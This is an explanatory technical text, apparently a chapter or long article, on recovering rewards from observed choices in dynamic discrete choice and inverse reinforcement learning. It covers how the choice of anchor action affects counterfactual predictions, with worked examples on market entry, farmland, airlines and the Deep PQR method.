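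The entering and leaving firm passes because its two actions lead to different states. Two of the rewards in the table, one with no payment on leaving and one with a payment of 0.38, give identical choices at β = 0.9. A less patient owner with β = 0.5 would enter with probability 0.39 and stay with probability 0.72 under the first reward, but 0.35 and 0.68 under the second. Leaving comes at least a year after entering, so a payment on leaving does less to offset a high entry cost for an owner who discounts heavily.

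It is hard to find two owners with the same payoffs and different, known degrees of patience. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factors along with the rewards, so the discount factors would not need to be known in advance. A deadline can also help, because the approaching end changes how much the future matters. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that stays the same over time can be recovered from a problem of fixed length.

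Changes of environment are more common. A new bridge changes where roads lead, but probably not how much drivers dislike hills. A new law on market entry is riskier to use because it may change the cost of entry as well as the transitions, and the choices made before and after the law would then come from different rewards.

### Judging a candidate anchor

Before using an anchor, an analyst should ask whether the decision-maker can take that action in every state and takes it often enough to estimate its probability from the data. The analyst should also ask whether the action's payoff is known or was set to zero for convenience.

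In market entry, staying out works well as the anchor for firms outside the market, because it is nearly always possible and they often choose it. It works less well for firms already inside, which would have to leave. A profitable incumbent may almost never leave, so the probability of leaving is hard to estimate, and what the firm would receive or pay on leaving is often unknown. If incumbents' accounts measure their profits well, a state-dependent anchor avoids both problems by using staying in as the anchor for incumbents and staying out for other firms.

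In Rust's bus study, the choice is whether to replace an engine. Kang treats replacement as the anchor and its cost as something the analyst specifies in advance, whereas van der Laan and colleagues list the replacement cost among the parameters to be estimated. The two treatments can be compatible. If a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one, replacement has a constant payoff, and the choices determine every reward up to a constant even when the price is unknown. The analyst can then estimate the replacement cost by fixing one more number, such as a running cost of zero for a new engine. The payoff from replacement could vary, however, if old engines have a resale value that falls with mileage. A more serious difficulty is that few companies replace nearly new engines, so the data contain hardly any replacements at low mileage. Keeping the engine is far more common,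 but its payoff is the running cost at each mileage, which is usually what the analyst wants to learn.

A shopper can always buy nothing from a given shelf, and usually does. Van der Laan and colleagues mention such an outside option as a case where setting the payoff to zero may be reasonable. For a sandwich it probably is. For coffee or washing powder, a shopper who buys nothing this week may have plenty at home or may have run out, and the payoff from buying nothing is very different in the two cases. If the analyst doesn't observe how much the shopper has at home, the recorded state is incomplete, which is a problem beyond the choice of anchor. "Nothing" may also include buying the same product at another shop, in which case its payoff depends on that shop's prices.

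Drivers and robots rarely have a payoff-free action. A driver who does nothing keeps moving at the same speed, which is harmless on an empty road and disastrous behind a stopped lorry. Every road a driver might take uses time and fuel. The analyst can treat arrival as an absorbing state with a value of zero, but this fixes V in only one of the n states, because a driver in the middle of a trip can't move directly to arrival. For a robot in a deterministic simulator, it may be better to assume that the reward depends only on the state, provided the condition on links between states holds. For human drivers, the choice of road plainly affects the reward too, so data from a second road network, or from the same network before and after a large change, are more promising.

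## What a wrong anchor does to predictions

An analyst who fixes the wrong payoff for the anchor action can still fit the recorded choices perfectly. But analysts usually recover a reward to predict what a decision-maker would do under new conditions, which economists call a counterfactual. Some counterfactuals are the same whatever payoff the analyst gives the anchor, but in others a wrong payoff can give the predicted effect the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

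Kang's phrase for the anchor assumption, "a normalization, not a restriction", is right for fitting recorded choices but not always for predictions. Suppose the anchor really pays r(s,a₀) and the analyst assumes that it pays nothing. Let Φ(s) be the discounted total that the decision-maker would collect by taking the anchor in every period from s onwards:

Φ(s) = r(s,a₀) + βE[Φ(s')|s,a₀]

Subtracting the shaping term Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a] from every true reward makes the anchor's payoff exactly zero and gives the reward that the analyst recovers. Predictions from this recovered reward are right only if it and the true reward still lead to the same choices after conditions change.

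### A firm that can sell its assets

Take the firm that stays out of a market with probability 0.5 when outside and leaves with probability 0.2 when inside, with β = 0.9. Setting "out" to zero gave a reward of −0.82 for entering and 0.56 for staying in. Suppose that a firm leaving the market actually sells its assets for 1. A firm that always chose "out" would collect this once if it started inside and never if it started outside, so Φ is 1 inside and 0 outside. Adding the shaping term back gives the true rewards:

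r(1,in) = −0.82 + 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.72

r(2,in) = 0.56 + 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.66

r(2,out) = 0 + 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1

Entering really costs 1.72 in the first year, but the firm also acquires assets that it can sell a year later, and that sale is worth 0.90 today. The zero anchor deducts this 0.90 from the cost of entry. It also makes the yearly profit 0.10 too low, because staying another year delays the sale, which costs the firm 0.10.

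If the government pays every entrant a subsidy of 0.50, the reward for entering rises by 0.50 in both versions, so the gap between them doesn't change. The transition probabilities don't change either, so the gap is still pure shaping and the predictions must be the same. Solving the model again with either reward gives a probability of 0.55 for entering and 0.75 for staying in. Incumbents leave more often because returning has become cheaper. Under both versions, the subsidy is worth 1.03 to a firm outside the market.

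If the subsidy is a percentage, the predictions no longer agree. Suppose the government covers half of the entrant's first-year loss. An analyst using the zero anchor would calculate this grant as 0.41, when it is 0.86. The analyst would then predict a probability of entry of 0.54 instead of 0.58, and a probability of staying of 0.76 instead of 0.70.

### When half of all attempts to enter fail

Suppose instead that a regulator starts rejecting half of all entrants, but only after they have paid the cost of entering. A firm that chooses "in" from outside now has an even chance of ending up in either state:

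Q(1,in) = r(1,in) + 0.9 × [0.5V(1) + 0.5V(2)]

The other three Q equations stay as they were. Solving all four together with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) gives these values:

| | Zero anchor | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| V(1), outside | 5.87 | 4.88 |
| V(2), inside | 7.20 | 7.68 |
| Q(1,out) = 0.9V(1) | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Q(1,in) | 5.06 | 3.93 |
| Q(2,out) = r(2,out) + 0.9V(1) | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Q(2,in) = r(2,in) + 0.9V(2) | 7.04 | 7.58 |
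| Probability of trying to enter | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Probability of staying in | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The probabilities follow from the differences in Q. With the zero anchor, for example, the Q-value of "in" is 0.22 below that of "out" for a firm outside, so the firm chooses "in" with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.22)), or 0.44. Before the change, the probabilities were 0.50 and 0.80 under both rewards. The analyst using the zero anchor therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but only about half its size.

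The error comes from the resale value of 0.90 that the zero anchor deducted from the cost of entry. That deduction was right when every entrant acquired assets to sell. Now only half of them do, so the expected resale value is 0.45 and the net cost of trying to enter is 1.72 − 0.45 = 1.27, but the analyst is still using 0.82. Putting −1.27 into the zero-anchor model gives the correct probabilities of 0.39 and 0.90.

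The same calculation works for any change in transition probabilities. Write E for the expectation under the old transitions and Ẽ for the new ones. In the new environment, the true reward is equivalent to the zero-anchor reward plus

β(Ẽ[Φ(s')|s,a] − E[Φ(s')|s,a])

The analyst omits this term. It is zero if the anchor's payoff is wrong by the same amount in every state, since Φ is then constant. Otherwise, its size depends on how far the change moves the decision-maker between states with different values of Φ.

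The prediction also depends on whether rejected firms pay the entry cost. If they paid nothing, trying to enter would be a 50-50 gamble between the old "in" and the old "out", in both payoff and next state. The resale value and the entry cost would both halve, and the two rewards would again give the same prediction. A firm outside was indifferent on average between "in" and "out", so the gamble would be worth the same to it as either one, and the probabilities would stay at 0.50 and 0.80.

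### What estimated entry costs contain

Industrial economists often estimate three unknown amounts: the fixed cost a firm pays each year it operates, its entry cost, and the exit value it receives on leaving. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, show that the choices determine only two combinations of the three, even when the analyst already knows the firm's variable profit. These are

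entry cost − exit value

fixed cost + entry cost − β × expected exit value next year

In the example, the first combination is 1.39 under either reward. Under the zero anchor, all of it is entry cost, but the true entry cost is 2.39, of which the firm can recover 1. Subtracting variable profit from the second combination gives 0.82, the cost of entering the market and leaving after one year.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found that most applied papers set the exit value to zero, while some set the fixed cost to zero instead. Few explained what their estimates then measured. When the exit value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost equals the true entry cost minus the exit value. The estimated fixed cost equals the true fixed cost plus the current exit value, minus the discounted exit value expected next year. Setting the fixed cost to zero causes larger distortions, because the estimated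 entry cost and exit value then each include a discounted stream of all future fixed costs. Data on competing firms add restrictions that an analyst can test, but these don't separate the entry cost, exit value and fixed cost.

This can mislead even someone who only wants to interpret the estimates. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki describe an industry where firms buy equipment, pay a yearly property tax on it and resell it at a discount when they leave. Suppose the tax is 2 per cent of the equipment's price, resale recovers 80 per cent, and β = 0.95. If the exit value is set to zero, the estimated fixed cost includes 6 per cent of the equipment's price, of which 2 points are tax and 4 are the cost of postponing the resale by a year.

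### Which predictions do not depend on the anchor

The first results concerned choices between two actions. Aguirregabiria showed in 2010 that, over a finite horizon, the analyst can predict the effect of adding known amounts to payoffs without knowing the payoffs. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki extended this to an infinite horizon, as did Andriy Norets and Xun Tang in 2014. Norets and Tang also allowed for multiplying all payoffs by a common number. Both pairs found that predictions after a change in transition probabilities generally do depend on the normalization.

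*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) is the most general treatment. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for counterfactuals to be identified under almost any change to the model. When each action's new payoffs depend only on its own old payoffs, the condition follows from tracking the error that a wrong anchor introduces.

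Suppose the assumed anchor payoffs are wrong by δ, a column with one number per state. The other actions' recovered payoffs are then wrong by M_aδ, where M_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP₀)⁻¹ is the matrix that links every payoff to the anchor's. Let the counterfactual replace each column of payoffs r_a with H_a r_a + g_a, where the analyst knows the matrix H_a and the added amounts g_a. The errors become H₀δ for the anchor and H_aM_aδ for action a. They do no harm if they amount to shaping in the new environment, whose own matrix is M̃_a. For this to hold whatever δ is, we need

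H_a M_a = M̃_a H₀ for every action a

The condition involves only the planned change, β and the transition probabilities, so an analyst can check it before estimating any reward. The known amounts g_a do not appear in the condition, so they cannot make a prediction depend on the anchor.

In the example, δ is 0 outside and 1 inside, and M_aδ for "in" is −0.9 outside and 0.1 inside. When half of all entries fail at the entrant's expense, M̃_aδ is −0.45 outside and 0.1 inside. The payoffs haven't changed, so H is the identity matrix on both sides, and the condition fails.

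The table gives their main results.

| Change | Does the prediction depend on the anchor? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to payoffs | No |
| Multiply every payoff by the same number | No |
| Remove an action, leaving the other transitions alone | No |
| Replace the shock distribution with another known one | No |
| Change payoffs by percentages that differ between actions | Yes |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for one action only | Yes |
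| Give one group all of another group's payoffs | Yes, unless M_a is the same for both |
| Add an action | Yes, unless it is a suitable mix of existing actions |
| Change the transition probabilities or β | Yes, unless every M_a stays the same |

The costless rejection in the example is a mix of existing actions. Removing an action can have large effects that an analyst can still predict without knowing the anchor's payoff. If the government stopped admitting new firms to the example market, leaving would become permanent, so under both rewards the probability that an incumbent stays would rise from 0.80 to above 0.99.

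The percentage changes in the table are common in applied work. Kalouptsidi and colleagues list studies of exporters, supermarkets, nursing homes and hard-drive makers that model subsidies as percentage cuts in entry or sunk costs. They also reconsider Rust's bus study, which predicted how often a company would replace engines at different replacement costs. The predicted effect of raising all replacement costs by 10 per cent depends on the normalization, unless the cost is the same at every mileage, as Rust assumed.

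Converting a subsidy from money into the model's units doesn't require an anchor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider payoffs with an unknown fixed part, which depends on the action and the firm's own state, and a part proportional to an observed market return. If the return varies enough, firms' choices determine how strongly payoffs respond to it, even though they don't determine the fixed part.

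This structure also lets an analyst predict the effect of more volatile demand without knowing the anchor's payoff, because demand affects only the part of the payoff that the choices determine. Most published counterfactuals with changed transitions are of this kind, but they rely on the assumption that entry costs and exit values don't move with the market. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's main example of a failing counterfactual changes how land prices evolve, and land prices affect the entry cost, the fixed cost and the exit value. Using demolition prices, Myrto Kalouptsidi found that the scrap value of ships varies dramatically with market conditions.

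Welfare is harder to predict than behaviour. If every payoff in the example doubled, both rewards would predict the same choices, but the value of a firm in the market would rise by 1 more under the true reward than under the zero anchor, because the sale price would double too. For known additions to payoffs, the two rewards predict both the same choices and the same changes in welfare.

### How large the errors can be

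Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm facing high, medium or low demand, with β = 0.95, an entry cost of 9, a yearly fixed cost of 5.5 and an exit value of 10. They then recovered the payoffs from exact choice probabilities. Setting the exit value to zero gave an entry cost of −0.5, so the firm appeared to be paid for entering. Setting the fixed cost to zero gave an entry cost of 113.5 and an exit value of 120.

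A subsidy of 0.9 led to identical predictions in the true model and both estimated ones. A 10 per cent cut in the entry cost is the same subsidy in the true model, but the estimated models gave very different results:

| | Before | True effect | Exit value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering, low demand | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Probability of staying, medium demand | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
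| Gain in value to a firm outside, low demand | – | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

If the exit value is set to zero, the entry cost becomes negative, so taking 10 per cent off it makes entry less attractive and the subsidy acts as a small tax. If the fixed cost is set to zero, the subsidy is 11.35 instead of 0.9, and the firm repeatedly enters and exits to collect it.

They studied American farmland. Each year the owner of a field either plants crops or doesn't, and the state includes how long the field has been out of crops. The data cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, with records back to 2008 for 132 counties. They first set the fixed part of the payoff from not planting to zero in every state, as coauthor Paul Scott had done in earlier work. They then dropped this restriction and used land sale prices as a measure of V. A statistical test rejected the zero restriction.

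The two sets of estimates differ on how a year without crops affects the cost of planting. Under the zero restriction, planting costs an average of $722 an acre on a field that had crops the year before and $2,584 after a year without them. The estimates that use land prices are $1,229 and $1,119. These are more believable because a fallow year lets the soil recover, though the confidence intervals are wide.

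Both models give the same long-run elasticity, 0.57, for permanently higher crop returns, a change that affects only the part of the payoff that the choices determine. The researchers then imitated a fertilizer tax by raising the cost of replanting by a tenth of the estimated benefit of a fallow year. With land prices, the average estimate of that benefit is about $110 an acre, so the change is a tax of $11. Under the zero restriction, the average estimate is about −$1,860, so the change becomes a subsidy of $186. The reported long-run change in cropland is −0.16 with land prices and 0.32 under the zero restriction, which the researchers read as a 32 per cent increase.

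The farmland results show that routinely setting the anchor action's payoff to zero can determine the sign of a policy prediction in real data. They don't establish which prediction is right, because nobody observed the tax, and using land prices itself requires assuming that a field sells for what it is worth to its owner.

An analyst with no anchor could correctly predict the effect of a known subsidy or a ban on new entrants. Kang and colleagues therefore go too far in their 2025 paper on empirical risk minimization, which holds that counterfactual analysis is impossible when rewards are known only up to shaping. This is the opposite extreme from Kang's lecture note. Their warning is fair, however, for anyone who wants to use a recovered reward in a different environment, as machine-learning researchers often do. For example, disabling two legs of a simulated ant, as in the AIRL test,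 changes the transition probabilities, and predictions about such changes usually depend on the anchor.

### A test with an invalid anchor

Geng and colleagues tested *Deep PQR* when no action has the reward it assumes for the anchor. They simulated a decision-maker with a ten-dimensional state, five actions, and a reward meant to depend only on the state. They picked one action at random as the anchor and compared *Deep PQR* with AIRL, which assumes a state-only reward, and with a method that assumes a linear reward. AIRL recovered the reward most accurately.

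The algebra explains why an anchor does badly here. If the true reward is r(s) and the analyst sets the anchor's reward to zero, the recovered reward is

r̂(s,a) = β(E[Φ(s')|s,a] − E[Φ(s')|s,a₀])

A wrong anchor turns the reward for being in a state into a reward for actions that lead to better states than the anchor does. A robot that values being at its charging station would appear to value moving towards it but not being there. The recovered reward reproduces the robot's behaviour in the original building, but if someone rearranged the corridors, it would still reward the old movements, even where they no longer led to the charger.

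The experiment gives little evidence of how serious such errors are in practice. Geng and colleagues report the errors only in a plot. They measured how well each method recovered the reward but did not test predictions in a changed environment. The simulated transitions were deterministic except at the edge of the state space, which also suited AIRL. The formula they print for the state-only reward contains the action, so it is unclear which reward they simulated.

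### Using outside data, bounds or a narrower question

The most direct remedy is to find out the anchor's actual reward. In the example, one record of a firm selling its assets for 1 would correct every reward. Where businesses or assets are often sold, their prices may measure V, as Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest. An analyst who knows V can compute the reward without an anchor, provided they can convert money into the model's units.

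If the payoff is uncertain, the analyst can report a range of predictions. Suppose the analyst knows only that leaving pays between 0 and 1 in the example. When half of all entrants fail at their own expense, the probability of trying to enter is then between 0.39 and 0.44, and the probability of staying is between 0.85 and 0.90. The analyst can therefore predict that entry will fall from 0.50, but not by exactly how much. This prediction depends on the assumed limits on the payoff. If leaving cost the firm more than 0.92, being inside the market would be worth less than being outside, and rejections would make firms more willing to try to enter, because a rejected firm avoids the cost of leaving.

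Aguirregabiria and Suzuki derive bounds on the fixed cost, entry cost and exit value. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds on counterfactual behaviour and on outcomes such as average welfare. When the outcome is a single number, its possible values form an interval, and they also provide methods to account for sampling error.

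An analyst can also use only predictions that don't depend on the anchor. For the changes covered by the matrix condition, the analyst can check a prediction numerically by altering the assumed anchor payoff in one state, recovering the rewards again and repeating the prediction, then doing the same for each of the other states. Because the condition is linear in the error δ, a prediction that stays the same in all n runs will stay the same for any anchor payoffs. If the prediction changes in some runs, the anchor payoffs altered in those runs are the ones worth finding outside data for.

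## Deep PQR and other adversarial methods with an anchor

The firm in the earlier examples had two states and known choice probabilities, so solving the anchor equation took a few lines of arithmetic. An airline deciding whether to fly between two cities considers the distance, the populations, its rivals and its own network, and few combinations of these occur more than once in the data. The analyst therefore can't count choices state by state, and needs flexible functions to estimate both the policy and what follows each action.

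Geng and colleagues designed *Deep PQR* for such problems. The method is named for the policy, Q-function and reward, which it estimates in that order with neural networks. The entropy term can have any positive weight, but the formulas here use a weight of one, as in their main experiments.

### Estimating the policy

Deep PQR begins with the adversarial training that AIRL uses, in which a simulated policy competes with a classifier. The classifier estimates the probability D that a state-action pair comes from the record:

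D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

Here f is the classifier's score and π is the simulated policy. The policy's reward for each decision is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the policy improves by producing decisions that the classifier misclassifies as recorded ones. At equilibrium, D is one half for every state-action pair, so f(s,a) = log π(a|s) and the simulated policy matches the real one.

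Geng and colleagues omit AIRL's terms for absorbing shaping, so the equilibrium score is just the logarithmic reward discussed earlier. They use this step only to estimate the policy.

They point out that any estimator of a stochastic policy would work. With finitely many actions, an analyst could train a network to predict the recorded action from the state. That needs no simulated decisions, whereas an adversarial method has to generate them with a simulator or a model of the transitions. In favour of the adversarial approach, Rawat and Rust cite a 2023 result by Kaji and colleagues that adversarial estimates are as precise in large samples as any estimates can be, provided the classifier is logistic and the model is correctly specified. But maximum likelihood has the same property, and the likelihood of a recorded action is easy to compute here.

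Matching behaviour is also not enough for the later steps, which use log-probabilities. These can be far off for rare actions even when the simulated policy looks almost identical to the real one.

### Fitting Q at the anchor

The next step solves the anchor equation, which Geng and colleagues write in terms of the anchor's Q instead of V. With g(s) for the anchor's known reward, it is

Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + βE[−log π(a₀|s') + Q(s',a₀)|s,a₀]

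The expectation covers only what happens after the anchor, so the relevant data are the occasions on which the decision-maker chose it. Geng and colleagues estimate the solution by fitted Q-iteration, a standard technique that replaces the expectation with repeated regressions:

1. Collect every recorded transition from a state s to a next state s' in which the decision-maker took the anchor, and start with an untrained network h(s).
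2. For each of these transitions, compute the target g(s) − β log π̂(a₀|s') + βh(s'), where π̂ is the estimated policy.
3. Retrain h to predict the targets from s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, N. The final h(s) is the estimate of Q(s,a₀).

Each target uses only the next state that was observed, so it may be too high or too low by chance. The regression averages the targets over similar states to estimate the expectation, so the analyst doesn't need to specify transition probabilities.

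Ordinary fitted Q-iteration is harder because each target depends on the best action in the next state, or on a log-sum over all actions, and the current estimate for any of those actions may be wrong. Here the target involves only the anchor, but the regression leaves out records of any other action. If incumbents leave a market one year in five and leaving is the anchor, this step does not use four fifths of their records.

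### From Q to the reward

Log-probability ratios extend the estimate to the other actions:

Q̂(s,a) = log π̂(a|s) − log π̂(a₀|s) + h(s)

To get from Q to the reward, the analyst still needs the expected value of the next state. For every recorded transition, whatever the action, the value of the next state is −log π̂(a₀|s') + Q̂(s',a₀). The analyst trains a second network to predict this value from s and a, which is a single ordinary regression with no iteration. The estimated reward is then Q̂(s,a) minus β times the prediction.

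The procedure can be worked out by hand for the firm that stays out of a market with probability 0.5 when outside and leaves with probability 0.2 when inside. Suppose that β = 0.9, "out" has zero reward, h starts at zero and each regression is exact. Choosing "out" always leads to the outside state, so every target in the first round is −0.9 log 0.5 = 0.62. In the second round every target is 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 1.19, and the targets keep rising towards 6.24 in later rounds.

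| Rounds | Q of "out" | Reward of "out" | Reward of entering | Reward of staying in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.56 | −1.39 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 4.06 | −0.22 | −1.04 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 6.21 | −0.003 | −0.83 | 0.56 |
| Exact solution | 6.24 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.56 |

Stopping early makes every reward too low by the same amount, which is harmless for predicting choices. The error is the same only because "out" leads to the same place from both states. In a larger problem, it would usually vary by state.

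The column for "out" also provides a simple check on the regressions. The last step doesn't force the anchor's estimated reward to equal g(s), so a clear difference between the two means one of the regressions has gone wrong. Agreement doesn't show that g was the right assumption, since the calculation would reproduce any g.

Very small probabilities cause problems in practice because their logarithms are large and unstable. Geng and colleagues suggest clipping the probabilities, which keeps the estimates finite but biases them. Suppose the decision-maker takes the anchor action in some state with probability 0.001, and the analyst sets the minimum at 0.01. The −log π term is then 4.61 instead of 6.91, and the state's estimated value is too low by at least 2.3 if the other states' values are right.

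### What the two theorems guarantee

Geng and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the exact policy. The estimates of Q at the anchor, Q for the other actions, and the reward are then all exact. The proof uses the same contraction argument that shows the anchor equation has a single solution. In this idealized case the networks have nothing to estimate, so the theorem shows that the formulas are correct but not that the method works with data.

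Their second theorem drops both assumptions and puts a limit on the average absolute error in the reward. The average is over states and actions distributed as in the training data. With n training examples, and with whatever probability below one the analyst chooses, the error is at most the sum of five terms:

| Source of error | Term in the bound | Value at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting h, in the worst of the N rounds | C(1 + β)/(1 − β) × regression error | 19C × regression error |
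| Fitting the expected value of the next state | regression error | regression error |
| Stopping after N rounds | C(1 + β)βᴺ | 1.9C × 0.9ᴺ |
| Error in the estimated policy | 2ε/(1 − β) | 20ε |
| Chance variation in the sample | of order √(log n / n) | the same |

C is a constant that grows with the largest possible reward and with gaps in the data. The regression error, √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), comes from a theory of two-layer networks by Arora and colleagues, where y is the vector of training targets and H is the matrix of pairwise similarities between training inputs. The error is small when similar inputs have similar targets, and it shrinks as n grows if the targets follow a pattern that such a network can learn easily.

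The first row shows the benefit of considering only one action. The bound for the Q-function multiplies the regression error by C/(1 − β), which is 10C at β = 0.9. For general fitted Q-iteration, the factor is 2βC/(1 − β)², or 180C at the same β.

The number of rounds, N, matters least. The proof ends with the term 2R(1 + β)βᴺ/(1 − β), where R is the largest reward. This term is larger than the one in the theorem, but at β = 0.9 it equals 38R × 0.9ᴺ, which is about a thousandth of R after a hundred rounds.

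Policy errors are more worrying. The bound multiplies ε, the largest error in log π̂ over all states and actions, by 20. Geng and colleagues conclude that policy errors don't accumulate enough to do much harm. This is generous, because with an error of 0.1 in one log-probability, or roughly 10 per cent in the probability, the bound allows an average reward error of 2, while the example firm's rewards are all smaller than 1.

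Actual errors can be far below the bound. If the analyst estimates that the firm stays out with probability 0.55 instead of 0.50, the largest log error is 0.105 and the bound allows a reward error of 2.1. But the estimated reward for entering moves only from −0.82 to −1.11, and the reward for staying in from 0.56 to 0.48. V is wrong by nearly the same amount in both states, so most of its error cancels.

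The theorem also depends on how well the data cover the relevant states. The anchor equation follows a decision-maker who takes the anchor action repeatedly, and C grows if this leads to states that are rare in the data. For example, if a bus company's anchor is to keep the current engine, repeating that choice takes the bus to mileages that no engine in the data has reached, where the networks have to extrapolate. Anchors that return the decision-maker to a common state, such as replacing the engine, avoid this problem.

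Other assumptions are less realistic. The proof requires extremely wide networks and independent training examples. Successive decisions by one firm are not independent. The proof also uses the same sample size n for both regressions, but in practice the regression for h has only the transitions that follow the anchor, and the bound multiplies that regression's errors by 19C.

### A simulated decision-maker

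To test the method against a known reward, Geng and colleagues simulated a decision-maker whose state is a point in 5, 10, 20 or 40 dimensions. There are five actions, numbered 0 to 4. The reward is the action's number times the hyperbolic tangent of a weighted sum of the state and the action, divided by four times the sum of the weights. Action 0 therefore always has zero reward, which makes it a valid anchor.

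Each action shifts every coordinate of the state by a fixed amount, from −0.5 for action 0 to +0.3 for action 4. If a shift would take the decision-maker outside the state space, the decision-maker moves to a random state instead. Geng and colleagues solved this problem with β = 0.9, ran the resulting policy for 50,000 steps, and applied four methods to the recorded data.

Each of the three methods compared with Deep PQR lacks something the problem requires. Maximum-entropy IRL treats Q as the reward. AIRL, this time with its step for separating the reward from shaping, assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the action. SPL-GD, a method by Ermon and colleagues, assumes a linear reward function. Before comparing rewards, Geng and colleagues shifted the three methods' estimates to give action 0 a reward of zero. Taken literally, this step would turn any reward that depends only on the state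 into zero everywhere.

Deep PQR recovered the reward most accurately, and maximum-entropy IRL did worst. Errors grew with the dimension of the state. Deep PQR estimated the Q-function less accurately than maximum-entropy IRL early in training but much more accurately later. Geng and colleagues attribute this early inaccuracy to Q̂ being the sum of three networks' outputs, all of which are inaccurate at first.

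These results appear only in plots, and the plot of reward errors cuts off mean squared errors above 9. The paper doesn't give the weights in the reward formula, so a reader can't tell how large the errors are compared with the reward. If the weights sum to one or more, for example, no reward exceeds 1 in size, and an estimate of zero everywhere would have a mean squared error below 1.

This ranking is expected from the algebra, because the true reward is nonlinear and depends on the action, and a method that rules out either feature can't recover it with any amount of data. But the experiment does show that a correct anchor can keep its advantage through three stages of network training, even with 40 dimensions. It tests how Deep PQR handles random transitions less well, because transitions are random only at the edge of the state space.

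### Airlines choosing city pairs

In the airline study, Geng and colleagues applied the method to real firms, combining public flight schedules with company data from the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics for the 60 busiest metropolitan areas, which form 1,770 pairs. The state includes the distance between the cities, their populations, passenger density on the route, the number of non-stop competitors, the airline's share of flights at each end, and whether it already flies the route. The anchor action is not entering, which has a reward of zero. They set β to 0.95, trained on data from 2013 and 2014, and tested on January 2015.

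The list of 11 carriers is puzzling because TWA, America West, Northwest and Continental had all stopped flying under their own names before 2013, and the paper doesn't explain how they could have made entry decisions in those years.

The estimated rewards for American Airlines look sensible. Its five most rewarding markets all involve Dallas, the site of its largest hub, and earlier research had found that hubs reduce the cost of serving connecting routes. Deep PQR also predicted the airlines' decisions in January 2015 better than SPL-GD did, as measured by the likelihood of the recorded choices, though this comparison appears only as a plot. The comparison is evidence that a flexible reward predicts better than a linear one, but it can't support the assumption that staying out has zero payoff, because other anchor payoffs would lead to the same choice probabilities.

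Geng and colleagues then varied the number of non-stop competitors in every market from 5 to 9 and computed each airline's average reward for entering and average probability of entering. They again report the results only in plots. Most airlines became less likely to enter as competitors increased, especially the smaller ones, but American Airlines became more likely to enter.

It would be odd for an airline to prefer crowded markets, and Geng and colleagues attribute the result to unobserved confounders. Suppose some routes have strong business demand that the recorded state doesn't capture. Such routes attract both American and its rivals, so in the data American enters more often where there are more competitors, even if each competitor reduces American's profit. For future work, Geng and colleagues suggest using instrumental variables, which here would be factors that change the number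 of competitors without otherwise affecting a route's profitability.

Confounding is a plausible explanation for the rise for American, but extrapolation could also produce it. Few of the 1,770 city pairs can have had nine airlines competing non-stop, so the networks were probably extrapolating. If confounding is the cause, it may also have biased the estimates for the other ten airlines, making their declines too small even though they have the expected sign.

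The anchor matters little in this exercise. The number of competitors is part of the state, so if the change affects only the current state, an analyst can read the entry probabilities directly from the policy estimated in the first step. The analyst would need the reward to predict the effect of a lasting change in competition, such as a rule that kept more rivals on every route, because that would alter the transition probabilities. Such predictions usually depend on the anchor's payoff.

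### Putting the anchors inside the classifier

Deep PQR brings in the anchor after adversarial training has finished. In their 2026 study of serialized fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang build it into the training. They start from the full version of AIRL, whose score has separate parts for the reward and the shaping:

f(s,a,s') = r̂(s,a) + βh(s') − h(s)

Once r̂ can depend on the action, it is no longer separate from h. Adding any Φ(s) to h changes the score by βΦ(s') − Φ(s), and if the state and action determine the next state, a change in r̂ can cancel this exactly. Rawat and Rust describe immediate payoffs as entangled with the anticipation of later ones.

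Lee and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming that quitting has zero reward and leads to an end state with zero value. In the classifier, these conditions become r̂(s,exit) = 0 and h(s_end) = 0, so the score for quitting is −h(s). At equilibrium this score equals log π(exit|s), so h(s) is the same V(s) calculated earlier from the share of readers who quit. With h fixed, the score for reading on determines the reward for reading on. The econirl implementation reimposes both conditions after every training step, so the networks can't drift towards a shaped reward.

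Like AIRL, the method has a weakness when the next state is uncertain. Suppose that 60 per cent of readers go on after an episode, and that the next episode is equally likely to be gripping or dull. After a gripping episode 10 per cent of readers quit, and after a dull one 50 per cent do. With β = 0.9, the correct reward for going on is log(0.6/0.4) − 0.9 × 1.50 = −0.94. The score should equal log 0.6 = −0.51 in both cases, because readers decide before they know which kind of episode comes next. Instead it is 0.21 if the next episode is gripping and −1.23 if it is dull.

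Training can reduce these misses by moving the two values of h closer together, but this worsens the fit to the quitting decisions, so the recovered reward is a compromise. Deep PQR avoids this problem because its last regression predicts the average value of the next state.

An exit that ends the problem would also simplify Deep PQR, which would not need fitted Q-iteration because the value of the end state is already known. An analyst could estimate the probabilities of reading, waiting and quitting with an ordinary network, compute V from the quitting probability, and run one regression to get the reward. The anchors identify the reward in both methods, and adversarial training is one of several ways to fit it.

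### Readers with different rewards

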